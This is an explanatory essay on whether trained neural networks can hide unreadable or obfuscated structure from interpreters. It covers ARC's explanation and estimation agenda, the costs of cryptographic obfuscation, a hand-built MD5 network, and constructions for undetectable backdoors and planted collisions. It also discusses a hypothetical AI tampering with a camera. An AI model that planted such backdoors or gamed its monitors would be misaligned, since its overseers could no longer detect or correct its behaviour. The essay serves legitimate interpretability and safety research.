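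Machina iO, a research team supported by the Ethereum Foundation, recently measured how much time and storage obfuscation takes. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a summary of a podcast interview with the team, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50 GB file. If the circuit has four input bits and one output bit, a 16-entry table that fits in two bytes describes it completely, so the obfuscated version is about 25 billion times as large. A language model with 25 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would also take up 50 GB.

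Even these figures probably understate the cost. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, listed what the team's implementation still lacked that summer. It encrypted a fixed key instead of an entire circuit, it left out a step needed to get from a weaker form of obfuscation to iO, and its parameters might have been too optimistic to be secure. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography* quotes Ethereum's co-founder, who called the running time of iO "literally galactic" and wrote that cautious parameters can lead to running times longer than the lifetime of the universe. (Implementations from the 2010s handled somewhat larger programs in a few hours, but they relied on multilinear maps, whose security attackers have since undermined.)

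Some parts of obfuscation are quickly getting faster. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), the paper behind the implementation, replaces one step that most constructions share. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park estimate that the new step is at least 2^118 times as fast as the old one and takes less than 10^(−31) per cent of the total running time. The remaining steps are still so slow that they call iO "far from practical". PSE, the Ethereum Foundation programme that houses the team, scheduled in its roadmap the obfuscation of programs with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026.

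Cryptographers don't yet know how to obfuscate programs without a large computational overhead, but they have not proved that the overhead is necessary. An obfuscator also has to work on every circuit, while a network would only need to hide one particular thing. A cipher alone takes little computation. In Shamir's construction, one S-box takes 1,024 ReLU units, and AES-128 applies 160 S-boxes, so about 164,000 units would be enough for all of them. The overhead is therefore a strong argument against gradient descent producing iO, but a weak one against it producing disguises that need less computation, such as the obfuscated reporter in ARC's counterexample, which only has to be hard to adapt to other tasks.

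### Half an obfuscation

Gradient descent needs each small step to help. A half-built eye can still detect light, but a half-encrypted message may be useless to everyone.

Take the encrypted bit v from the previous section, and suppose training tried to change gradually from sending v to sending v ⊕ f, where f is a pseudorandom bit that the early and later layers can both compute. Partway through, the early layer would send

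(1 − a)v + a(v ⊕ f),

with a rising slowly from 0 to 1. If f = 0, this is always v. If f = 1, it is a when v = 0 and 1 − a when v = 1. At the halfway point, a = ½, both values are ½, and the later layer can't recover v for those applicants even if it knows f. The network makes worse decisions there than at either end, so ordinary training would turn back.

Training could get around this barrier if the network had spare units. It could keep the channel that sends v in plain form, build the encrypted channel next to it, and remove the plain one once the encrypted one worked. None of these steps has to make the network's decisions worse, but the encrypted channel wouldn't improve them either, so optimizing for the task wouldn't favor building it. A penalty for detection wouldn't favor it at first either, because an interpreter would still find the plain copy of v.

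Gradient descent can fail to learn a computation whose parts are useless until all of them are in place. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and trained it to output the parity of the k slopes. Recognising one slope is easy, but it doesn't help with the final answer unless the network also recognises the others and combines them. They trained one version only on the final answer and another on the individual slopes as well. The second version did much better after 2,500 training steps than the first did after 20,000, and at larger k the first made no progress. Nothing in an ordinary training set would reward the intermediate stages of an obfuscation either.

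Some evidence weakens this case. In one experiment by Barak and colleagues, training one layer at a time could not work, but training all the layers together did. The long plateaus in their experiments also show that a flat loss curve does not always mean the gradient is missing. And Alice and Bob, the two networks that learned to encrypt, changed their code together when the objective rewarded them for preventing a third network, Eve, from reading their messages. Gradient descent can therefore find a simple joint code if the objective rewards partial secrecy. To produce cryptographic obfuscation, it would need a path on which every stage improves the objective, and nobody has described one.

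### Learning a function and reaching an implementation

The results on parities and pseudorandom functions concern which functions gradient descent can learn, whereas obfuscation concerns how a network computes a function, which may itself be very easy to learn. The parity of ten bits is easy to learn, for example, and an obfuscated circuit for it computes the same function as the chain and the tree, so a theorem about what training can learn applies equally to all three. Similarly, obfuscating the loan network after training leaves its decisions exactly as learnable as before.

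This is the main gap in the case against obfuscation by gradient descent. The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. If two sets of weights w and w′ give the same output on every input, then

F_h(w) = F_h(w′)

for every target h. The loss alone gives training no reason to prefer the readable version, or the unreadable one.

Implementations of the same function have the same loss, so other factors determine which one training reaches. For example, a ReLU unit with a positive incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b contributes b·ReLU(ax) = ab·ReLU(x). The pairs (1, 6), (2, 3) and (√6, √6) all have the product 6, so they compute the same function. Many developers add weight decay, a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 37 for the first pair, 13 for the second and 12 for the third, so weight decay pushes training toward the third. The starting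 weights, the architecture, the learning rate and the order of the examples can also affect which implementation training reaches.

Some of these influences should work against obfuscation. An implementation that needs billions of extra gates has many more nonzero weights, and weight decay penalises each of them. But this is again an argument from size, and it hardly applies to compact obfuscation. Weight decay doesn't reward readability, and the smallest weights that do a job may do it in a way nobody can understand.

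The learning theorems don't establish that gradient descent can't produce obfuscation inside a network. In a strongly obfuscated program, most intermediate values would presumably look random to an efficient reader, and it is plausible that gradient descent can't learn to compute such values because it can't learn functions that look random. But the theorems concern a particular target, drawn at random before training, that training has to find. A network that encrypts its own intermediate results could use any key, as long as its later layers match its earlier ones. Learning a cipher whose key was chosen in advance is hopeless, but the variance bound doesn't cover settling on any one of a vast number of possible keys.

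(Nor do any of these arguments cover structure that is hard to read although no cipher or obfuscator produced it, such as the computational hardness found in some random matrices.)

### What people have read in trained networks

If theory can't determine which implementations gradient descent reaches, the obvious next step is to look at some. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning that it subtracts 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more. Nobody had told the network how to do this, and it did not use the method taught in schools. It treats each number as an angle. For a few whole numbers m, it sets ω = 2πm/113, represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of ωa and ωb, and combines these using the trigonometric identities for sums. It then scores each possible answer c by

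cos(ω(a + b − c)).

For a = 100 and b = 50, the right answer is c = 37, so a + b − c = 113. The angle is then a whole number of turns, and its cosine is 1, the largest possible value. The method is strange but quite readable once someone thinks to look at angles.

Later that year, Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on modular addition don't all use this method. Changing the architecture could lead to a different algorithm for the same task, which is direct evidence that the function doesn't determine the implementation. Both of these implementations turned out to be explainable.

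A developer can also push training towards implementations that are easier to read. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero, so that each unit connects to only a few dozen others. For each simple task they chose, the researchers cut the model down to the smallest part that could still perform it. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. An early layer uses two units, one to detect any quotation mark and the other to tell the two kinds apart. In a later layer, an attention operation finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The researchers found that this circuit could do the task with the rest of the model deleted, and that the model failed at it without the circuit's few connections.

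For a model of a given size, forcing more weights to zero simplifies its circuits but makes it less capable, although larger models offer a better trade-off. Explanations of more complicated behaviours, such as keeping track of a variable's type, were only partial. OpenAI acknowledges that the models are much smaller than the leading ones and that large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted.

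These studies show that gradient descent often reaches readable implementations on simple tasks, but not how often it does so in general, because the researchers chose tasks they had some hope of explaining and developers don't normally train sparse models. If a large language model contained an obfuscated component, a study of quotation marks would be unlikely to find it.

Some small networks are harder to explain. In 2026, ARC published a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, and reported that it could not yet fully explain some of them. ARC's standard is demanding, since it wants an explanation good enough to estimate a network's performance from the weights, but each network is still small enough that its weights would fit on a few sheets of paper.

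### Unexplained networks and obfuscated ones

Such failures do not show that training obfuscates, because people fail to explain networks for many other reasons. They may be looking for the wrong kind of structure. The weights of the modular addition network, for example, were hard to interpret until Nanda and colleagues showed what to look for. A network may also rely on hundreds of small approximations that each help slightly, in which case any accurate explanation will be long. And some of the facts a language model stores, such as the capitals of countries, have no underlying principle, so a full account of them would be a list.

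Failing to explain a network is weak evidence that it is obfuscated. Suppose researchers fail to explain 90 per cent of ordinary networks and every obfuscated one. A failure then multiplies the odds that a network is obfuscated by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 1.11 to 1,000. Failure would be much stronger evidence if researchers could explain nearly all ordinary networks, but they are very far from that.

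A failed attempt to interpret a network also tests only one method, whereas cryptographic obfuscation has to defeat every efficient one. Cryptographers treat a problem as hard after people who know exactly what they are trying to break have failed for decades, and preferably after someone has proved that breaking it would also solve other well-studied problems. No trained network has undergone comparable scrutiny.

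ARC's small networks are hard to explain even though they have almost no room for cryptography. A single S-box from Shamir's construction of AES would not fit into their 1,500 weights. The difficulty almost certainly comes from something more ordinary, and larger networks presumably contain more of it.

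## The case that an explanation can be found during training

The proofs about obfuscation apply only to a reader who receives a finished program. Paul Christiano, who runs ARC, uses this limit to answer the worst-case view. He accepts that an efficient method can't explain an obfuscated circuit from its code alone. But some process had to find that circuit, and he argues that finding the plain version is just as easy. If gradient descent can reach an obfuscated network, a second search running alongside it should be able to reach an explanation.

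The claim is clearly true of anyone who uses an obfuscator, since they need the plain program before they can obfuscate it. Gradient descent doesn't start from a plain program, so Christiano needs a separate argument for that case.

### Two searches side by side

He gives that argument in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, which uses a weaker standard for explanations than most interpretability research does. The explanation can be as large as the network and doesn't have to be readable by humans. It only has to be specific enough to distinguish different causes of the same output. In ARC's diamond-in-a-vault example, it would have to distinguish predictions of a safe diamond from predictions of a tampered camera.

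Christiano also assumes that researchers will find a formal definition of an explanation and an efficient way to score candidates against it, neither of which they have yet. With both, finding an explanation would be a search with a measurable goal, like training.

The simplest hope is that explanations are smaller than the models they explain. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters. An equally large explanation of why the words "happy" and "smile" tend to occur together in its output would be useless to a human reader, but a computer could search for one while searching for the model.

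An exhaustive search for a model that takes 40 bits to write down covers 2^40 candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. If the model's explanation takes 30 bits, an exhaustive search for the explanation covers 2^30 candidates, or about 1.1 billion. The second search finishes about a thousand times sooner, as long as scoring an explanation takes no longer than testing a model.

The length of a random search depends on how rare good solutions are, and size is only a proxy for that. If one in every thousand 40-bit models worked, a random search would find one after about a thousand tries, but finding a single good 30-bit explanation would take about a million times as long. The argument therefore requires good explanations to be at least as common as good models. Christiano could reply that a model that is easy to find by chance probably has little structure to explain.

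Local search starts from one model, tries small random changes, and keeps those that lower the loss. Suppose we have a good explanation of the current model, and the next improvement takes 10 bits to specify, so the search needs about a thousand tries to find it. If updating the explanation also takes at most 10 bits, a parallel search will find the update in about the same time. The starting model is random and needs hardly any explanation, so if the parallel search finds an update at every step, it will end with a full explanation of the final model.

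Obfuscation fits this argument well. Changing one gate of a plain program and obfuscating the program again can change the obfuscated code almost everywhere. A local search on the obfuscated code would have to find all those changes at once, while the explainer would only have to find the changed gate and record the obfuscator's random choices.

Gradient descent is harder to analyse than local search because it calculates which direction lowers the loss instead of trying random changes. Christiano thinks that if the argument works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too. The parity functions from the previous section are a reason for caution. A secret subset of 100 bits takes only 100 bits to describe, but the gradient gives almost no information about it. The score of an explanation might similarly stay flat until the explanation was nearly complete. Gradient descent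 could then find the model and miss the explanation, even if the explanation was much shorter than the model.

### When the explanation is larger than the model

Christiano himself rejects the claim that explanations are always smaller than models. His counterexample is the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. He estimates that these rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down.

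Suppose someone fills a huge grid at random, runs it, and notices that activity in one place tends to precede activity in another. The cause may be gliders, patterns of five live cells that travel diagonally across the grid. Other regularities might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules do. Someone searching only for the rules would have no reason to find such a pattern.

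But a pattern can cause a strong correlation only if it appears often. A glider with a border of dead cells around it fills a block of 25 cells. If each cell starts alive with probability ½, a given block contains a glider of a given shape and orientation with probability 1/2^25, or about 1 in 34 million. A grid of a billion cells would start with about 30 of them, and an explainer that looked at a billion random blocks would find about as many. If a pattern is too rare to appear at the start but often forms later, the explainer can run the rules until it appears.

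Christiano therefore revises the bound so that finding an explanation should take no more computation than finding the model and running it. The revision matters for neural networks because their weights are like the rules of the game, and the structure that explains a behaviour may form only when the network processes an input. ARC conjectures that the revised bound holds. It has "no strong argument" for this in the worst case, but it knows of no compelling counterexample.

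### Two mechanisms behind one answer

Telling which of two mechanisms produced a given output is easier than explaining the whole network, and it is what the bank needed to flag unusual loan approvals. If no efficient algorithm can tell the mechanisms apart, better interpretability won't help, and even a developer with a correct label for every training example couldn't train a network to do it. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem as a game between an attacker and a defender.

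ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes its hardest case from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random number a smaller than n and dividing a^n by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. For n = 7 and a = 2, 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes. For n = 15 and a = 2, 2^15 = 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 fails. The test is fast even for enormous numbers because repeated squaring reaches a high power in a few steps.

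Every prime passes for every choice of a. Most composite numbers fail for many choices, so a few repetitions detect them. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

| Prime factor p of 561 | p − 1 | 560 ÷ (p − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 280 |
| 11 | 10 | 56 |
| 17 | 16 | 35 |

561 passes because the last column contains only whole numbers. Fermat proved that if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, a^560 leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of the three primes that doesn't divide a, so a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes does divide a, both remainders are 0. All three primes therefore divide a^561 − a, so 561 does too.

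A number n with no repeated prime factor passes the Fermat test for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself. A Carmichael number, which is composite, meets it through a series of coincidences, so it passes the same test as a prime but by a different mechanism.

The difference hardly matters for numbers chosen at random, since Carmichael numbers are rare, but it matters a great deal when someone searches for a number that passes the test and has some property that few primes have. For example, no prime above 3 is divisible by 3, so a search for a number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every a can only return Carmichael numbers, starting with 561. Christiano worries that searching for actions after which the camera shows a diamond could go wrong in the same way.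 If protecting the diamond is hard, most of the actions that produce this image may tamper with the camera.

Mathematicians can tell the two kinds of number apart with the Rabin–Miller test, which looks at the intermediate results of the Fermat test. For 561 and a = 2, it writes 560 as 16 × 35 and starts with 2^35, which leaves remainder 263 when divided by 561. Repeated squaring gives remainders 166, 67 and then 1, since 67² = 8 × 561 + 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 must be composite.

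This shows that an efficient test exists, but the parallel-search argument also requires that a search could find this test about as easily as the Fermat test. Christiano sees no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into the stronger test automatically, and the stronger test is more complicated. He hopes that someone could describe a stronger test by pointing to parts of the Fermat test and adding "randomize these parts". If that description were shorter than the Fermat test, a parallel search might find it in time. Even then, he notes, one of the two problems might be easier for gradient descent than the other.

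The history of primality testing is discouraging here. Fermat stated the theorem behind his test in 1640, and mathematicians found the stronger tests only in the 1970s, although few had looked for one in the meantime.

Christiano knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same output and no known efficient algorithm can tell which one was responsible. But he gave only about a 20% chance that all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable in a sense strong enough to rule out undetected camera tampering. Failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence for a claim as broad as one about every possible circuit. Some calculations also detect that a structure exists without finding it. For example, computing a determinant can show that a group of people can be paired up, even if each is willing to work with only some of the others, without identifying the pairs.

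The primality example involves no cryptography and no obfuscator, and the Fermat test is short enough to understand completely. The example therefore poses a threat to interpretability that the obfuscation theorems don't.

### Turning the training run into advice

ARC's 2026 plan applies the parallel-search argument by recording new structure while the network trains. An explainer turns the record into an advice string. An estimator then uses this string, the finished weights and a description of the likely inputs to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic. The developer trains the network further to lower the estimate.

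By the selection argument, that last step could favour disguises that the estimator misses. ARC believes that making an interpreter robust against this requires monitoring training. A disguise would have to form during training, and the explainer could record it then like any other structure.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the idea more formally, as a version of the Matching Sampling Principle for trained networks. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed determines the starting weights and the training examples used at each step. The conjecture is that for every T there is an explainer E that takes the same seed, runs for at most a constant factor longer than T, and outputs an explanation E(s). An estimator G then receives the weights, the explanation, a randomly chosen question c and a tolerance ε. For the loan network, c might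 specify an occupation and a home town, and the question would be how often the network approves applicants who match both when their other details vary at random.

Write m for the network's true average output on question c, and V for the variance of that output. The conjecture requires

average of (G − m)² ≤ ε² × average of V,

where both averages are over random questions and random seeds. G may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. The right-hand side is the error that someone would make by running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results. With ε = 0.01, G has time for 10,000 runs and must do at least as well as a sample of 10,000. The question c prevents a trivial solution, because with only one question to answer, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

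G must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC hasn't fully defined. Roughly, G has to derive its answer from the structure of the computation, not from an assumption that the network behaves on untested inputs as it did on tested ones. Otherwise G could just sample, which is of little use for a catastrophe that almost never happens.

Structure can make the probability of a rare event much easier to estimate. Suppose the explanation shows that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. Its probability is then 10^(−18), so observing one catastrophe would take about 10^18 random inputs. Estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying them takes only about 3 million.

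If the explainer takes as long as training, producing the network takes twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. It is harder to say what form the advice should take. ARC's best guess is some kind of compression, meaning a shorter program that can rebuild the weights. One example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any human games. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a very short program describes it completely. But running that program means repeating the training, so ARC imagines adding a series of longer descriptions that run faster. ARC says it is "unclear" whether an explainer could find such compressions during training.

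By the end of 2025, ARC had come closest to a solution for trained weights in networks with one very wide hidden layer, where gradient descent adjusts only the weights after that layer. ARC calls this setting fairly narrow. The advice here is a set of tables describing a polynomial that approximates most of the network's computation. ARC believes an explainer can learn the tables during training, but it had not finished working out how to get an estimate from them quickly enough.

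The estimator doesn't have to be able to check the advice. Suppose a training algorithm draws thousands of random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. An explainer with access to the training run can record that the network is unusual, but it can't supply a short proof, so the estimator has to use the advice unchecked. This is acceptable for a developer who runs both programs. But a bank that buys a finished network from a consultancy would have to trust the consultancy's advice string, observe the training, or pay to repeat it. A developer who starts from somebody else's trained network has the same problem.

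### Whether a short digest is enough

Advice is practical only if it is short. In ARC's conjecture, it can be at most a constant factor longer than the weights, but a training run involves far more data than that. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, asks whether some short digest of the run would always be as useful as the full record. Aaronson states Neyman's question in terms of a function f that anyone can compute efficiently. The n²-bit input x represents the training data and all the random choices, and the n-bit output f(x) represents the trained network.

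Some properties of the network may depend only on f(x) but be infeasible to compute without x. Neyman asks whether there is always a digest g(x) that is efficient to compute from x, is at most a constant multiple of n bits long, and makes all of these properties easy to compute.

Aaronson proposes a counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large primes p and q, and let

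f(x) = b^x mod N,

which is the remainder when b^x is divided by N. Here b is an element of large order, meaning that its powers go through many different remainders before they repeat. If the order is as large as possible for N, then f(x) also determines c^x mod N for every other number c that shares no factor with N. These values are the properties that we want to compute.

They are easy to compute from x by repeated squaring, but no efficient method is known on an ordinary computer for someone who has only f(x), because it would mean recovering enough of the exponent from the result. A short digest of x, its remainder on division by φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1), would be enough, because the powers of every such c repeat after φ(N) steps, if not sooner.

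For example, take N = 33 = 3 × 11, so that φ(N) = 2 × 10 = 20, and let x = 1234. Since 1234 = 61 × 20 + 14, the digest is 14. With b = 2, whose powers repeat every 10 steps (the longest possible for 33), the "trained network" is 2^1234 mod 33 = 16, and 2^14 gives the same result. For c = 5, both 5^1234 and 5^14 leave remainder 31. The digest takes 4 bits, compared with 11 for the original record, and is still enough to compute everything we wanted.

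Computing this digest requires φ(N), and anyone who knows φ(N) can easily work out p and q. Factoring 33 is trivial, but factoring a number with thousands of digits is infeasible on an ordinary computer. The digest exists, but nobody can compute it from the training record without factoring N. Aaronson also sees no way to compute any other digest that would serve the same purpose, though he hasn't proved that it's impossible. A large quantum computer could factor N, so the example wouldn't hold for someone who had one.

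If he is right, watching the training run isn't always enough. An explainer would have to keep a record much longer than the network, or give up on some questions that the full record could answer.

### Secrets that nobody has

One might object that the RSA example depends on somebody who knows p and q and keeps them from the explainer. Geoffroy Couteau, a reader of Aaronson's blog, suggested a version that uses homomorphic encryption and should be secure against quantum computers. Aaronson liked it but had the same worry, because someone has to choose the key, encrypt it, and keep it secret. He asked why, in machine learning, the training process wouldn't have access to the whole history of how the encrypted key was produced.

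The RSA version may work even if nobody knows the factors of N, since Aaronson suggests that anyone could pick N at random. (Most random numbers aren't products of exactly two primes, but very large ones often have large prime factors that are infeasible to find.) This is a serious difficulty for Christiano's argument, because picking N is quick and a complete record of how it was picked would not reveal the factors. So finding the plain version of a mathematical object is not always as easy as finding the disguised one.

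A defender of ARC's plan can reply that if secret values such as p and q appear nowhere in the data, the random choices or the calculations of gradient descent, the network can't contain behaviour that requires them. The weights in Aaronson's example consist only of b^x mod N, so the network is no better at computing c^x than an outside reader is. ARC similarly aims for the explainer to add each fact to the advice when the network learns it. If the network learned that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer, the estimator would have this information too, even if no human did.

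ARC mentions a case where this reply works even if the developers don't know what triggers the bad behavior. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose factors nobody has revealed. Developers could build a network that behaves catastrophically when its input contains those factors without knowing them, because checking them takes only a multiplication. An explainer that tracked the network as this check formed during training could describe the mechanism completely without the factors. The developers could then remove the check, even though testing would never have set it off.

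A network trained to recognise primes could use the Fermat test very successfully without containing anything that distinguishes 561 from a prime. An explainer that recorded everything the network learned would also lack this distinction, even though a person relying on the network's answers might need it badly. Christiano finds the corresponding situation with the diamond extremely weird, because the AI system would be tampering with the camera without in any ordinary sense knowing that it was, but he doesn't think this makes the situation safe to ignore.

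The reply also assumes that no outsider with secret information contributes to the training. Someone who knew the factors of N could use them to prepare poisoned training data, and the explainer would see the data but not the factors. ARC thinks learning about the data from samples is generally safe, because natural data isn't optimised to deceive anyone, but it makes an exception for data poisoning.

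### Christiano's odds

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, ARC's executive director, divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which is close to what mathematicians call the no-coincidence principle. He thinks this is very likely true. The second is that explaining a regularity is not much harder than finding it, as in the parallel-search argument. He considers this bet much riskier and puts its chances at "still less than 50-50".

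His evidence for the second bet is the history of mathematics, in which people have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex phenomena, so he hopes it can find their explanations too. The analogy is reasonable but gives little evidence about speed. The explainer has to keep pace with training, so an explanation that arrives centuries after the discovery, as with the primality tests, would be useless.

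He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, to do the same for networks trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. For a chess program, success would mean estimating how often it wins from a given position with less computation than playing out the games would take. The estimated chance of winning would fall in positions where the program had stopped trying to win, though the explanation wouldn't describe this change in words.

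These odds come from the plan's main advocate, who had just chosen to work on it full time, so they are probably not too pessimistic. Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the collection of small networks it published in 2026 would be a huge milestone. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

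## Whether unreadable structure needs a designer

Every obfuscated network described so far was made by running an obfuscator, and gradient descent doesn't run one. But even if nobody has run an obfuscator on it, a network can hold facts that no efficient reader can extract, and some of these facts need very little or no design. The evidence ranges from a network in which people chose every weight to networks in which nobody chose any.

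### A hash function built by hand

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a neural network as a puzzle. Anyone could download the weights and try to work out what the network did. It took a short text as input and returned 0 for almost every text people tried. The firm later described how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle.

All the weights were whole numbers, so Alex could see at once that somebody had designed the network. He found the last two layers easy to read. They compare 16 numbers from the earlier layers with 16 numbers stored in the weights. For each computed number v and stored number x, they calculate

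ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v = x and 0 otherwise. The final unit adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if all 16 numbers match.

The rest of the network was much harder, with about 2,500 layers of weights. Alex wrote the whole network as a system of constraints and gave it to a solver, which didn't finish. He then merged units that only copied a value forward, which cut the problem from about 2 million units to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Next he worked out the range of values each unit could take and switched to a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a logical formula. After a day it had reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000, but it got no further.

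Alex made progress only when he thought about the people who had built the puzzle. He reasoned that they must have wanted a function that nobody could run backwards by search. The usual example is a hash function, which turns a text into a short string of fixed length. The layer widths also repeated in 32 identical blocks, which was consistent with a hash function. He ran some texts through the network and compared the numbers that reached the final check with the outputs of common hash functions, and MD5 matched. He then worked out which units corresponded to which variables in MD5, and found a bug that the designers didn't know about.

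Alex could now fully explain the mechanism, but he still had no input that produced an output of 1. MD5 has 2^128 possible outputs, and there are 2^240 texts of 30 bytes. If MD5 spreads its outputs evenly, about 2^112 of those texts produce the stored hash. Triggers therefore almost certainly exist in enormous numbers, but nobody knows a feasible way to find one from the hash alone. Alex succeeded because Jane Street had deliberately picked two English words with a space between them. His first list, of the 10,000 most popular words, gave 100 million pairs and missed the answer, but a longer list contained it.

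Jane Street's designers wrote out MD5 without obfuscating it, and a patient reader recognised the algorithm, partly because it already had a name and a published description. A network produced by gradient descent might contain a computation that nobody has written down, and a reader couldn't find it by asking what its designer wanted.

### Backdoors in the random numbers

A dishonest consultancy could add a check of this kind to a useful network. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) described one way to do it. They attach a circuit that changes the network's output only if the input contains a valid digital signature. Someone who can only query the network would have to forge a signature to notice any difference, and one-way functions are enough to make forgery infeasible. But someone who reads the weights will find the signature checker, much as Alex found the comparison with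 a stored hash.

They hide a backdoor from readers of the weights by putting it in the random numbers that training starts from. Their main example uses random Fourier features, a simple learning method. In outline, the method draws random vectors g₁, g₂ and so on from a normal distribution and computes cos(2π g·x) for each vector g and input x. Training only chooses each cosine's weight in a final sum, whose sign decides the classification.

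The attacker draws the vectors from a slightly different distribution. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that they look like ordinary normal noise but are secretly correlated with a key vector b. This correlation puts g·b very close to a half-integer for every vector g, so adding b to an input moves every cosine by half a turn. Suppose g·x = 0.1 and g·b = 3.5. The feature is cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 before b is added and cos(2π × 3.6) = −0.81 after. All the features change sign, so their sum does too, and the classifier reverses its decision.

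Cryptographers call vectors like these "Gaussian pancakes" because they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers across a secret direction. Distinguishing them from ordinary noise is the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem, which is related to the LWE problem that much of lattice cryptography relies on. If CLWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even given all the weights. The attacker can leave the data and the training procedure unchanged and tamper only with the source of random numbers.

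That is much less design than an obfuscator needs, but the backdoor is nearly worthless. Goldwasser and her co-authors didn't analyse whether someone without the key could fool the network just as well, and Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn later pointed out that such a person can do better. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples against the CLWE-based network than the key provides, so applicants would have no need to buy the consultancy's help. Aaronson also mentions a version based on the problem of finding a clique planted in a random graph. He thinks further work is needed to clarify what the 2022 paper achieves.

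The criticism is about the backdoor's usefulness, not its secrecy. If CLWE is hard, the weights still contain a direction that no efficient algorithm can find.

### Collisions that nobody planted

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor that gives its holder a real advantage. It also works in networks with many layers, whereas the white-box constructions from 2022 allow only one hidden layer. The network has to meet three conditions:

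- The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix of random normal numbers, where m is much smaller than n, and training never changes this matrix.
- The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

Random matrices of this kind are a standard tool for compressing data because they roughly preserve the distances between data points. But the conditions exclude many ordinary networks. For example, a classifier with ten outputs usually has to compress again in a later layer, which breaks the second condition.

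The key is a vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1. To plant it, the trainer picks z at random and then draws every row of the matrix A from the normal distributions that make the row's product with z almost zero. For any input x, this gives

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x and x + z, so the network gives nearly the same output for both. Such a pair is called a collision. For example, the row (0.62, −1.15, 0.52) has a dot product of −0.01 with z = (1, 1, 1), so it maps (4, 7, 2) to −4.53 and (5, 8, 3) to −4.54. An attacker could use collisions to make a recognition system treat two different images as the same.

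Bogdanov and colleagues measure secrecy by the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, which is the largest difference any test can detect, however long it runs. This distance is of order √(m/n). They measure the key's strength by dividing the smallest difference between two outputs that an efficient attacker can achieve without the key by the largest difference the key's holder ever gets. This ratio grows roughly like 2^(n/m).

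Suppose n/m = 100, and ignore constants and logarithmic factors. The distance is then √(1/100) = 0.1, so someone who receives one network, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, can guess which it is with at most 55% accuracy. The strength of the guarantee is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, before some deductions. The theorem divides it by √(nm), which is 10,000 for m = 1,000 and n = 100,000, and this leaves 1.3 × 10^26. Depth reduces it further. With leaky ReLU units, which typically shrink negative numbers to a hundredth of their size where ReLU would output 0, the strength falls by a factor of 100 per layer, so 13 layers reduce it to about 1, and a deeper network needs stronger compression.

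An advantage of 0.1 is far from negligible in the cryptographic sense. Reducing it to 0.001 would take n/m = 1,000,000. Summing the squares of all the entries of A is a quick test that gets most of the available advantage. In an honest matrix, this sum averages mn. The backdoor shrinks each row's component along z, which lowers the average by about m. The sum has a standard deviation of about √(2mn), so the shift is only √(m/2n) standard deviations, or 0.07 in this example.

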